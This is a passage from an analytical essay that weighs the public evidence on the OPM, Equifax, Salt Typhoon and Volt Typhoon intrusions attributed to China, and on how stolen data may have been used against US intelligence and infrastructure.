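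The personnel files covered job assignments, performance ratings and training. The background checks were far more revealing. *OPM Data Breach* (Christensen, 2015) describes an eight-page form for people seeking low-risk jobs, mainly about where they had lived and worked over the past five years, and a 127-page form, the SF-86, for anyone who needed a security clearance. The SF-86 asked about foreign contacts and travel, psychological treatment, drinking, drug use, arrests and debts. A foreign recruiter could use the answers to work out whom to approach and what to offer or threaten.

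Investigators then added notes of interviews with relatives, colleagues and neighbours, and sometimes tax returns or polygraph results. OPM's announcement did not make clear whether the thieves had taken those as well.

Joel Brenner, a critic of Lindsay, called the OPM records "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service". Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said they would stay useful until the people in them "age off". The records included fingerprints, which OPM could not replace the way it could passwords.

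### Half the country's identity numbers

The Equifax intruders got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, the software behind the company's dispute website. Fortune (2017) reported that a fix had been available since 6 March 2017. Equifax's administrators noticed the intruders in July, after what prosecutors call a three-month campaign, so the company probably had several weeks to install the fix before the break-in.

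*Data Protection* (2018), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced Equifax's data loss to four weaknesses, including poor separation between databases. The consumer regulator, the FTC (2019), said the breach affected about 147 million people and accused Equifax of failing to take reasonable steps to secure its network. The company agreed to pay at least $575 million.

The four Chinese officers whom American prosecutors charged in February 2020 belonged to the army's 54th Research Institute. The Justice Department's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* describes about 9,000 database queries, which the hackers routed through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries. The hackers allegedly wiped log files every day.

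The hackers mostly took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. They also got driver's licence numbers for at least 10 million people and credit card numbers for about 200,000. This data is much less intimate than an SF-86. It may be most useful to a spy service for matching records, because a Social Security number shows which of several thousand John Smiths in a health insurer's files is the one in the personnel files.

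### Why joined files are worth more

CIA officers abroad may pose as diplomats, and a single stolen file will rarely expose them. But an analyst who found an American on the passenger list of a flight to Djibouti, with the State Department as the stated employer, could look for that person in the stolen personnel files. If real diplomats have records there and this person does not, the missing record suggests that the person may work for the CIA.

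Such gaps were plausible because American intelligence agencies kept their own database of people with clearances, called Scattered Castles. The agencies had refused to let OPM take it over because they feared hackers, although news reports claimed that some sharing had begun by 2014. Officials denied that the OPM theft had affected the database. Keeping it separate protected the officers' files, but could have made the officers' absence from OPM's records more conspicuous.

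Other records could confirm the suspicion. An officer travelling under a false name still has the same fingerprints, and former intelligence officials say that Chinese spies hacked biometric data from Bangkok's international airport. Health records might show where the officer's family lives. Telephone records, which Salt Typhoon later stole, would show whom the officer called.

A second clue can make undercover officers much easier to identify. In an invented example, 10,000 American officials pass through an airport in a year and 100 of them are undercover. A clue that picks out 90% of the undercover officers, and wrongly picks out 2% of everyone else, would flag 288 people, fewer than a third of them spies. If a second, unrelated clue worked equally well, about 85 people would match both, and 81 of them would be spies. Real clues would overlap more, so the second would help less, but the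 example helps explain why American officials worried about China's whole collection of data more than about any single theft.

### The CIA officers in Africa and Europe

The most detailed account of such data being used is Zach Dorfman's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, published in Foreign Policy on 21 December 2020. Three former US officials told Dorfman that, from around 2013, Chinese intelligence rapidly identified undercover CIA personnel who flew into African and European countries for sensitive work. In some cases, Chinese operatives began watching them as soon as they cleared passport control. The CIA was using these countries to meet or recruit Chinese sources whom it could not safely approach in Beijing.

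CIA officials thought Chinese analysts had combined stolen travel, health and personnel records. One former official called this a "suave and professional utilization" of the data.

Dorfman interviewed more than three dozen current and former officials for the series, but attributed the central claim to only three, all unnamed. He does not say how many officers were exposed or which dataset exposed any of them. Readers also cannot tell whether the three had separate knowledge or had all heard the same assessment. The CIA declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy did not reply.

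Dorfman also wrote that American officials lacked a "smoking gun". They had seen Chinese operatives following their officers and inferred that stolen data had made this possible. In an earlier era, Dorfman noted, they might have looked for a traitor or a breach in their secret communications. The CIA had suffered such a breach a few years before. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) reported that China began dismantling the agency's network in the country in late 2010 and executed dozens of suspected spies. Some of the captured agents may have described the CIA officers they had met, which would have helped China recognise those officers elsewhere without stolen data.

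Data still seems the better explanation for how Chinese operatives picked out officers on arrival in several countries, because captured agents could describe only people they had met. Two former CIA officials also told Dorfman that by about 2010 the Chinese security services had built databases of flights and passengers and were using them against foreign spies.

### Do the dates fit the OPM theft?

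The timing makes it hard to attribute these exposures to the OPM breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) shows that personal data began to leave OPM's network only in July 2014, and FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), based on an official timeline, gives the day as 3 July. But the CIA noticed the pattern around 2013, and Dorfman's sources described odd incidents from 2012, in which Chinese and Russian operatives approached the spouses of American officials who did sensitive work.

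An earlier theft that OPM's poor logs missed could explain this. An intruder was in the network by July 2012, and a former counterintelligence executive told Dorfman that US intelligence knew of the initial hack that year. However, the committee found no sign of activity before December 2013 linked to the theft of background and personnel records.

More likely, China identified the first officers from travel and other data, and the OPM files could have helped only with later cases. Dorfman's report is fairly good evidence that China used stolen data against the CIA, but much weaker evidence about what the OPM files contributed.

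### Other claims of use

The Los Angeles Times had made a similar claim earlier, during the Obama administration, in a report quoted in Truthdig's *China and Russia Are Cross-Indexing Hacked Data to Identify U.S. Spies*. Two US officials said that foreign services had combined clearance applications, airline records and medical insurance forms, and had compromised at least one secret network of engineers and scientists who gave technical help to American undercover operatives. The report's timing fits the OPM theft better, but the officials were again anonymous, and "compromised" could mean anything from suspicion to arrest.

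A criminal case also briefly seemed to involve the stolen OPM data. In 2018 the Justice Department announced that a woman had pleaded guilty in a scheme that used OPM victims' identities to get loans from Langley Federal Credit Union, but it then backed away from the link to the breach. Nextgov's *DOJ Admits Error Linking ID Theft Case to OPM Breach* (2018) quotes a letter in which an assistant attorney general told Senator Mark Warner that the victims had jobs and locations in common, so the data might have come from elsewhere.

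None of the claims below rests on a court finding, a named witness to the event or a published document.

| Claimed use | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| China identified CIA officers in Africa and Europe | Three unnamed former officials | Inferred by officials |
| Foreign services compromised a network of technical helpers | Two unnamed officials | Inferred by officials |
| Russia identified CIA staff at the US embassy in Moscow | Officials concluded that Russia had compared payroll payments, and thought the data might be OPM's, passed on by China | Inferred, with a speculative link to OPM |
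| China tried to recruit Chinese American translators visiting family | Attempts increased, and officials wondered whether OPM data was the reason | Suspected |
| China shaped applicants to pass US screening | The files showed what screeners looked for | Feared |
| Intruders altered clearance files | The Congressional Research Service knew of no evidence in July 2015 | Feared |
| China used Equifax data to target US officials | The FBI had seen no indication by February 2020 | Feared |
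| Criminals took out loans with OPM data | The Justice Department withdrew the link | Unsupported |

FBI Deputy Director David Bowdich made the bureau's statement on the day prosecutors announced the Equifax charges, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Chinese Hackers Charged In Alleged Cyber-Theft Of 145 Million Americans' Data* (2020). He was reporting what the FBI had seen so far. At the same event, Barr said the stolen data could feed China's artificial intelligence tools and help it create "intelligence targeting packages".

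### Why nobody found the data for sale

Criminals who steal millions of identities usually try to sell them. In September 2017 hackers were already offering what they said was Equifax data, but nobody could tell whether it was genuine. In 2019 the broadcaster CNBC asked eight experts where the data had gone. None knew, and it had never appeared on the hundreds of underground sites that sell such information, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. WTSP, a Florida television station, reported that the two main theories were that a foreign government was using the data to identify and recruit spies, or that criminals had found it "too hot" to sell.

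The indictment a year later made the foreign government the much more likely culprit. The OPM data followed a similar pattern. By July 2015, some sellers had tried to pass off other stolen records as OPM's, but investigators had shown that the records came from elsewhere.

An unsold database suggests that the thief was not after quick money, but it does not show that anybody used the data for spying. The data would stay off the market whether Chinese analysts searched it every day or never opened it. According to GAO's *Data Breaches* (2019), which cites a company that sells identity protection, a government can wait much longer than an ordinary identity thief before it uses stolen data, "if at all".

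The audit office also reported that only about 61 people had received payouts, averaging $1,800, from the identity theft insurance that OPM bought for victims of the breach. This is poor evidence that criminals never got the files, because hardly any victims of ordinary fraud received payouts either. About 10% of Americans aged 16 or older reported identity theft in a single year, so ordinary fraud alone probably hit hundreds of thousands of the 3 million people who had used OPM's protection services.

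The theft was expensive for the United States whether or not China used the data. OPM had committed about $421 million to protection services by November 2018. Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Dorfman that the intelligence agencies had assessed the damage from the OPM and other hacks and changed how they screened applicants.

### Did Clapper concede the skeptics' point?

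On 25 June 2015, Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the "leading suspect" in the OPM theft. He said that Americans would have done the same and that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." According to the Atlantic Council, Lonergan later quoted this in her article on SolarWinds to show that espionage is routine.

The remark fitted American policy. Washington responded to national-security spying with counterintelligence and reserved prosecution for spying that helped companies, so the Congressional Research Service thought charges over the OPM breach were unlikely. The Equifax case did not fit neatly into either category, because the accused were soldiers who had allegedly stolen the company's trade secrets as well as personal records. Barr justified the charges partly by saying that the United States did not indiscriminately violate the privacy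 of ordinary civilians. A skeptic could accept that the Equifax hack went too far and still consider the theft of government personnel files normal spying.

But Clapper's comment also suggests that such files have some value, since an intelligence chief who would have taken them without hesitating presumably expected to get something from them.

Skeptics have a stronger argument in Lindsay's point that collecting data is only the first step. Using personnel files takes little technical know-how, but someone must sort them, match them and get the results to officers in the field in time. Prosecutors blame a military institute for the Equifax breach, while congressional staff suspected two known hacking groups of the OPM breach. If different parts of the Chinese state held the two collections, they would have had to share them, which is doubtful if the bureaucracy is as fragmented and competitive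 as Lindsay describes.

A former senior NSA official told Dorfman that between about 2010 and 2012 Chinese intelligence went from merely stealing large datasets to sifting them rapidly, and began placing its facilities near language and data-processing centres. This is the most direct evidence that China could overcome the obstacles Lindsay described, though it comes from one unnamed person. It does not contradict Lindsay's main doubt, which was about advanced products.

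The surveillance also illustrates Gartzke's point that a government reveals itself when it acts on a secret. Some of the Chinese watchers were so obvious that American officials wondered whether they wanted to be noticed. Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, was fairly calm about the OPM theft because he thought officers should rely on good tradecraft and assume that their cover might fail. The known cases may understate China's use of the data, since more careful use would have left less to report.

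### Records that could settle the matter

The CIA probably holds much of the evidence needed to test the OPM explanation. It could compare officers the OPM files would have exposed with similar officers the files would not have exposed. If Chinese surveillance rose after July 2014 only for the exposed officers, OPM would be the likely cause. The damage assessment that Wise recalled may contain part of this comparison. Chinese search logs would be better evidence because they would show whose records analysts looked up and when.

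Neither government has much reason to publish such records. The American files could identify officers and the people they met, some of whom may still live in China or have relatives there. They would also show Beijing which of its surveillance the Americans had detected, including some that took sophisticated equipment to detect. These reasons could last as long as the people involved are alive.

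Some of the evidence may no longer exist. The House Oversight Committee complained that OPM had sent it more than 175 pages of almost entirely blacked-out visitor logs and had failed to preserve all the relevant evidence despite an order to do so. The committee's majority concluded that the damage to the intelligence agencies "will never be truly known", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*.

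## Does access built for police also let spies in? Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon's hackers took records of who called whom from American carriers, along with the contents of some calls and texts. At several carriers they also reached the lawful intercept systems, which telephone and internet companies must maintain so that police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Security specialists had warned for years that spies would exploit such systems. But these hackers got into the carriers' networks by other routes, and it is hard to tell how much extra harm the wiretap systems caused.

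### What the law makes carriers build

For much of the twentieth century, police tapped a phone by having the telephone company connect a wire to the customer's line. Digital exchanges and mobile phones made this harder, and the FBI asked Congress for help. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to design their networks for wiretapping. When a court orders it, a carrier must be able to pick out one customer's calls, pass them to investigators as they happen, and supply the numbers at each end. It must do this without the customer noticing and while protecting everyone else's privacy. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, extended these duties to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

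Congress foresaw some misuse, so under the Act a tap inside a carrier's exchange can start only with lawful authority and the active involvement of a carrier employee. That is a reasonable safeguard against a police officer who tries to tap a line without a judge's approval, but it offers much less protection against a hacker who has stolen an employee's password.

An intercept system has to store the numbers it is tapping, and a foreign spy service that read them would learn which of its officers and informants the FBI had noticed. It could bring them home, or keep using a tapped line to feed the FBI false information. The list is short and takes no engineer to interpret, so most of the obstacles that Lindsay described for stolen technology would not apply. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers who broke into Google a few years earlier had already reached a database of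 American surveillance orders.

### The Greek wiretaps and the 2015 warning

By August 2004, when Athens hosted the Olympics, somebody had secretly installed software on Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, had built wiretapping functions into them. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that carriers use to manage lawful taps, but the hidden software turned the functions on without it. It copied the calls of about a hundred people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several of his ministers, to prepaid mobile phones. In early 2005 a faulty update to the software stopped some text messages from arriving, and Ericsson found the code while investigating. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence.

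The intruders didn't have to write their own code for copying calls because the exchanges had built-in functions for it, but they still had to get deep inside the exchanges to use them. Because Vodafone had no management program, its staff had no list on which the extra taps might have appeared. A carrier that uses its intercept system regularly is more likely to notice extra taps, provided somebody compares the active taps with the court orders.

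Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Bruce Schneier, made the general argument in *Keys Under Doormats*, published in July 2015, when American and British officials were asking for a way to read encrypted messages. They wrote that each extra way into a system makes it more complicated, and that complicated systems have more flaws. Whoever held the keys would also become an obvious target, because a thief who broke in there could read everyone's messages. They cited OPM, then in the news, as a badly protected agency that had lost data important to many other agencies.

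CALEA requires less than those officials wanted, because a carrier does not have to decrypt messages that its customers encrypt themselves. But an intercept system also concentrates access in one place, so the argument still applies. The paper did not estimate how often intruders would succeed. Few break-ins to such systems were publicly known by 2015, but this was weak evidence that the systems were safe, since the Greek taps were discovered only because the intruders made a mistake.

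### What Salt Typhoon took

The FBI and CISA said in a joint statement in November 2024 that hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that was "subject to" requests by American police under court orders. It is unclear from that wording whether the hackers got the list of targets, the material police had collected about them, or both.

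The targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports*. The article also reports the FBI's assessment that the group targeted more than 80 countries, and that some 600 organisations received notice of a potential compromise. Many of those 600 may have lost nothing.

Salt Typhoon breached at least nine American telephone and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) also names Charter, Windstream and the satellite company Viasat, which Russia had attacked in 2022.

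Estimates of how many people the spying affected differ because they count different things. Anne Neuberger, a White House cyber official, said in December 2024 that the hackers had probably targeted the calls and texts of fewer than 100 people. They had collected records on a much larger number, many of them around Washington, apparently to work out which phones were worth listening to. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* that the operation let China track millions of Americans' locations in real time and record calls "at will".

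Cantwell and Neuberger could both be right, because Cantwell was describing what the hackers were able to do and Neuberger what they did. Neuberger's figure is better evidence of the operation's purpose, and it suggests selective spying like that done through SolarWinds. But counting only the people whose calls the hackers targeted understates the loss, because call records alone can reveal a journalist's sources or show which officials work together.

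The joint advisory of August 2025 gave the fullest official account. It drew on investigations in several countries up to July of that year (CISA, 2025). According to NSA, it names three Chinese companies: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. China's foreign ministry says that Washington has no convincing evidence and should stop its own cyberattacks.

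The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which helped issue the advisory, says the stolen data can let Chinese intelligence identify targets and track their communications and movements around the world. But as with the OPM files, no government has published an example of the data being used.

### Did the wiretap systems make things worse?

On the public evidence, the hackers did not get in through the wiretap systems. Cantwell cited investigators who found equipment that carriers had not updated in years, weak passwords, and routers still missing security fixes that had been available for seven years. The joint advisory likewise says the hackers used publicly known flaws.

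Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a Chinese state think tank, did not accept that China was responsible but gave the Global Times much the same account of how the hackers got in. Chen quotes Li as saying that the hackers relied on known flaws and stolen accounts, then moved around using the carriers' own routing connections.

The wiretap systems' contribution to the losses varied with the kind of data stolen. Carriers keep call records to bill customers and run their networks, so a carrier with no wiretap equipment would have lost those records too.

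It is harder to tell how much the intercept systems helped the hackers get the contents of calls. Nextgov/FCW reports that compromising these systems allowed the spies to target officials' phone calls. But the hackers also controlled large routers, and someone who controls a router can usually make it copy the traffic passing through. They would then have had to find a particular person's calls in that traffic, which an intercept system would have done for them. The agencies have not published a technical account of how the hackers obtained each person's calls, so it is unclear how many they would have missed without the intercept systems.

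CALEA's critics' strongest example is the information about police surveillance, which the hackers could reach because carriers had to connect wiretapping equipment to their networks. Without CALEA, police would still have tapped phones and carriers would still have kept some record of the court orders. But the law made wiretapping quick, standardised and possible from a distance, which would also be useful to spies.

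The hackers had already entered the phone companies' networks when they reached the intercept systems, so those systems were more a valuable target than the "open door for Chinese intelligence" that Cantwell described. Better network security would have protected both the intercept systems and the call records, whereas repealing CALEA would have left the call records exposed.

In its advice to the public, the government has moved towards accepting the argument of *Keys Under Doormats*. The FBI, which had complained for years that encryption obstructed its investigations, joined other agencies in urging Americans to use encrypted messaging apps. These apps hide the contents of messages from the carrier, and therefore from anyone who has broken into the carrier, as well as from police with a wiretap order. They do not stop the network from recording where the phone is.

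### Are the hackers out?

T-Mobile says it removed the intruders early. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, in 2024 and cut the cable of a compromised machine. T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach, so a carrier could catch the intruders if it looked hard enough.

Other carriers may not have looked as hard. In June 2025, Nextgov/FCW reported that outside lawyers had told incident response staff at two large American carriers not to search for signs of Salt Typhoon. The account came from one unnamed person, who did not name the companies. If the account is true, some carriers' statements that they had found nothing would be very weak evidence that they had not been breached.

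AT&T and Verizon say that their networks are now secure. Both told Senator Maria Cantwell that the security company Mandiant had assessed their networks, but they refused to give her the assessments. Mandiant also declined, apparently on the carriers' instructions. On 3 February 2026 she asked the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, to call the two chief executives to testify. Her letter, in the committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, cites reports that the hackers were probably still inside American carriers and might have broken into email accounts used by congressional staff.

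A carrier has good reason not to publish a list of its weaknesses, because the next intruder could use it, but that does not explain why senators could not read the list in confidence. The dispute fits Joel Brenner's argument about companies' reasons for silence, although this dispute is about how much damage remains rather than whether an intrusion happened.

The assessments might also show how the hackers used the intercept systems. Until someone outside the carriers reads them, any claim about whether the hackers have left rests largely on trust.

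In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, the FCC ruled that CALEA, the wiretapping law, already required carriers to secure their entire networks against unlawful access. It also proposed that they certify their security plans every year. On 20 November 2025, under its new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC reversed the ruling in a party-line vote and chose to rely on cooperation with the industry. According to Cantwell, the FCC conceded in its decision that hackers were still exploiting the weaknesses.

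Deb Jordan, a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, testified that December that she was not convinced carriers would do enough for long without a strong system of verification. In September 2026 Cruz and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, introduced a milder bill that would set up a group from government and industry to write voluntary security practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). It also provides for independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Certification could meet part of Jordan's objection, but mainly at companies that choose to take part, and those may not be the ones with the oldest routers.

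### The warning that CISA kept back

On 19 November 2026 the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) released a 111-page report that CISA had kept from the public for four years. Independent experts had written it for the agency in June 2022, more than two years before the public heard of Salt Typhoon. According to Bloomberg's account in Claims Journal, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), the experts found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks and described the situation as "perilous". They wrote that intruders could readily compromise the networks from anywhere in the world, and that few people yet understood this.

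Much of the report concerns Signaling System 7, the messages that telephone companies exchange to connect calls and to find phones using another company's network. Engineers designed it when fairly few companies were involved and they trusted one another, and a network may answer a request without properly checking who sent it. Someone with access through a telephone company abroad can therefore find out where an American's phone is, and in some cases redirect its calls or texts. The report also covers Diameter, a newer system that serves a similar purpose.

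Senator Ron Wyden had been asking for CISA's report on US telecom vulnerabilities since July 2022. According to Wyden, in *Wyden Calls for Release of Unclassified Report on National Security Threats*, CISA marked the report "For Official Use Only" although it was unclassified, and in 2023 let his staff read it only at the agency's office. In 2025 the Senate voted unanimously for its release. That July the agency said it intended to publish the report "with proper clearance", according to Communications Daily's *CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities* (2025). Three months later it still had not done so, according to *Wyden, Warner Demand Release of CISA Report*, from Wyden's office. EPIC eventually obtained a redacted copy through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

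Kevin Briggs, a former senior CISA official who helped commission the report, told Bloomberg that his superiors had blocked its release. He said they feared its criticisms and its call for more regulation would damage the agency's relations with telephone companies. CISA argued in court that the report contained privileged information. It also said it had not adopted the recommendations because the report made technical claims without the information needed to verify them. The second argument might justify caution about acting on the report, but it hardly explains why outside experts could not read it and check the claims.

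Wyden said in 2025 that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. Prevention was unlikely because the hackers were already at work before the report existed. New rules could at best have shortened the operation or limited its spread.

The report stressed a different weakness from the one the hackers used to get in. A former US official told Bloomberg that Salt Typhoon had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another former official said the group had not used it to get into American networks. Both spoke anonymously, but what they said agrees with the official account that the hackers got in through unpatched routers. Rules that dealt only with SS7 would probably not have kept the hackers out, though broader rules that made carriers install security fixes might have.

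CTIA, the mobile industry's trade group, says that the report contains nothing new about the security of American networks and that 4G and 5G do not use SS7, but it leaves out Diameter, which 4G networks do use. In an FCC filing described by the digital rights group EFF, Briggs cited reports that somebody had exploited these weaknesses to track one person in the United States in March 2022 and three more subscribers that April. But CTIA told the FCC that the three largest carriers and a smaller one had detected no such incidents since 2018, according to 404 Media. CTIA's statement depends on the carriers' ability to detect this tracking, and several carriers had failed to notice Salt Typhoon for years.

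The 2022 report was right that foreign spies could get into American telephone networks, but the Salt Typhoon spies did not use the method in its main example. The report's secrecy also complicates the skeptics' complaint that agencies frighten people with warnings they cannot check, because here an agency kept the warning secret, apparently in part to avoid offending the industry.

### Chinese carriers and Western routers

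Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's cyber security agency, thinks policymakers had concentrated on the wrong problem. He writes that for nearly a decade the debate over telecoms security, especially in the United States, was mostly about banning Chinese companies. After Salt Typhoon, Congress confirmed a $3 billion programme to replace the remaining Chinese equipment in American networks. Yet by his account, every part of the operation exploited Western equipment. The joint advisory supports his account, since the flaws it lists are in products from American companies such as Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks.

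The bans on Chinese equipment may still have helped. That equipment might have given the spies an easier way in, and its absence from many networks may be part of the reason they used other makers' routers. But Martin argues that the bans did nothing about the age and condition of what remained. He also thinks companies will not fund enough upgrades out of a sense of duty. He says British carriers themselves asked for legal requirements because voluntary spending on security no longer worked in such a competitive market.

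On 4 August 2026 the House Select Committee on China reported in *Stranger Pings* that China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom still had extensive operations in the United States, years after the FCC had denied or revoked their licences. Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* explains that the FCC's decisions did not require the companies to remove equipment, leave data centres or cut private connections. China Telecom's American subsidiary had equipment at ten sites where networks connect but kept no traffic-flow records of its own, so its staff could not tell whether the parent company had changed how data was routed through that equipment.

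The committee also looked for a link to Salt Typhoon. Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can deliver to, and mostly accept these announcements without verifying them. Investigators examined routing records for 22 to 25 September 2024 and found 58 groups of addresses that CISA had tied to Salt Typhoon's servers. China Mobile's international network appeared in the routes to those addresses at least 192 times. The committee argued that this helped keep the servers reachable while American defenders tried to shut them down.

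That number means little without a comparison. China Mobile is an enormous carrier, so its network must also lie on the routes to many harmless servers. To establish that the link was unusual, the committee would have to show that China Mobile appeared more often on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers than on routes to similar servers nearby. The committee conceded that the routing evidence did not definitively connect the company to the hacking, and it did not accuse the American subsidiary's employees of knowing about it. Li Yan similarly objected that nobody had technically demonstrated a causal connection. The committee's broader finding, that a company can lose its licence and keep its equipment in place, does not depend on Salt Typhoon and has much better support, including company records and sworn interviews.

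The committee recommended a targeted programme to remove equipment, more power over the private connections, better protection against false routing announcements, and requirements for foreign-controlled operators to keep logs. Marc Rogers, a telecoms security consultant, agreed with much of this but told Defense One that expanding the replacement programme would be economically unrealistic and could disrupt carriers, comparing it to bulldozing a city and building a new one. He also expected China to work around any country that tightened its rules alone. Better routing checks would help regardless of who made the equipment, but American carriers would still need to install the seven-year-old fixes they had neglected.

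## Does access to infrastructure show a plan to attack it? Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon's hackers took little from American utilities except passwords, whereas Salt Typhoon's copied call records and conversations that a spy service could use at once. In February 2024, US agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. The group is not known to have sabotaged anything in the United States, so the agencies' conclusion depends on whether investigators can tell what intruders intend before they do any harm.

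### What the agencies concluded

CISA and its partners based the February 2024 advisory on their own work at utilities, transport operators and telephone companies that the group had entered. In some cases the hackers had got in at least five years earlier. Some victims were small organisations with weak security that supplied larger ones or served important places. The hackers usually broke in through a router, firewall or remote-access device, then used tools already on the victims' systems.

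The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself in office networks so that it could move across to control equipment and disrupt it. They did not say that China would do this, only that they were concerned about the potential. Governments prepare for wars they hope to avoid, so signs of preparation do not show a decision to attack.

### From behaviour to intent

The agencies wrote that the hackers' choice of targets and pattern of behaviour did not fit traditional espionage. This argument is persuasive for small water utilities, although a spy might still use one to reach a better-defended customer, as the SolarWinds spies may have done with some of their victims. It is weaker for telephone companies, whose records intelligence services want.

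Not all of Volt Typhoon's victims were utilities. Kapko reports that by October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, had notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, universities and government bodies. Volt Typhoon may well have spied on some of them.

What the hackers took is better evidence. At one victim they apparently copied the password database from three servers over four years, and at another they copied it twice in nine months. Security companies saw the group steal passwords and study the network but take no other data. A spy who wanted documents would have taken them, and a ransomware gang would not have waited years to ask for money. Someone who wanted to keep their access would behave this way, but that doesn't show what they wanted the access for.

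The best evidence of a plan to attack is the hackers' interest in machinery. They tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment, and in some cases the passwords they had stolen would have let them in. The agencies thought such access could let them tamper with the cooling of server rooms or with energy and water controls. Someone looking for office secrets would not need it. But the agencies confirmed only one case in which the hackers had moved into a control system, and wrecking a system takes much more than reaching it, as Sandworm's short-lived attack on Kyiv's power supply suggests.

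The care the hackers took to stay hidden is the weakest clue, because spies and saboteurs both need secrecy. It does count against the hackers being criminals in a hurry, and against the idea that China originally meant to frighten the United States, since that would have required Americans to notice the threat.

Preparation for sabotage explains all of this behaviour, whereas spying would still have to be reconciled with the fact that the hackers tried the controls and left the files. Some official and scholarly sources still describe the activity as theft. Bamber and Shelley classify the incident as data theft and hijacking. In April 2026 CISA and its allies said groups such as Volt Typhoon were using hijacked home and office devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Both descriptions cover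 what the hackers visibly did, so they don't contradict the judgement about purpose.

Another argument is based on who the hackers work for. A researcher interviewed by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, said that China's civilian intelligence service and its contractors typically collect intelligence, while the army typically prepares attacks on infrastructure. According to The Washington Times (2026), US intelligence agencies have linked Volt Typhoon to the army's Cyberspace Force. This is supporting evidence at best, because the officers charged over the Equifax breach also belonged to the army, and they allegedly stole personal data. If analysts linked Volt Typhoon to the army partly because of what it was doing, the link would add no new evidence.

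Canada's cyber agency, which joined the 2024 advisory, judged that the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than to American infrastructure. That fits preparation for a war with the United States in particular. The agency expected such a war to harm Canada anyway, because the two countries' systems are connected.

### Guam and the "illusion"

Guam shows why an army might want this access. The American territory has fewer than 200,000 people, but it lies close to China, and a US military base covers just over a third of it. TechRadar's *Guam's critical infrastructure is under attack*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes signs of intrusion at the Guam Power Authority, the island's only power utility. The US Navy is the utility's biggest customer and used 20% of its power in 2023. A blackout during a fight over Taiwan could slow the American response.

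Frank Lujan, the chief technical officer for about 40 of Guam's government agencies, said he had seen no evidence of a compromise and spoke of the "illusion of Volt Typhoon". He knew the local networks, so his doubt deserves some weight. But private companies run most of the island's critical infrastructure, and hackers who log in with real accounts and delete the logs would leave little evidence for him to find.

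The public evidence about the power authority is limited, however. Investigators noticed small anomalies, such as irregular logins, that made Volt Typhoon the top suspect but did not prove it was responsible. The agencies confirmed in 2024 that the group had entered networks on Guam but did not name the organisations. There is good evidence that the hackers were in networks on the island, but much less that they could have turned off the Navy's power.

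### Beijing's denials and the Geneva meeting

In public, China calls Volt Typhoon a criminal ransomware gang with no state behind it. Hot Air's *Volt Typhoon* (2024), a post on an American political blog, quotes Chinese state media on a foreign ministry press conference that April. The ministry was commenting on a report that accused US agencies of blaming China to win bigger budgets, and Microsoft and other companies of wanting government contracts. American skeptics had suspected their own officials and contractors of similar motives in 2011. But the ransomware explanation fits poorly with a group that kept its access for five years without any known ransom demand. China has also given a different explanation, that Volt Typhoon is a CIA asset.

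Chinese officials may have acknowledged the Volt Typhoon intrusions in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a secret meeting with the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva in December 2024, they linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing US support for Taiwan. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the newspaper's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The remarks surprised the Americans because Chinese officials usually blamed criminals or accused the United States of hacking, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

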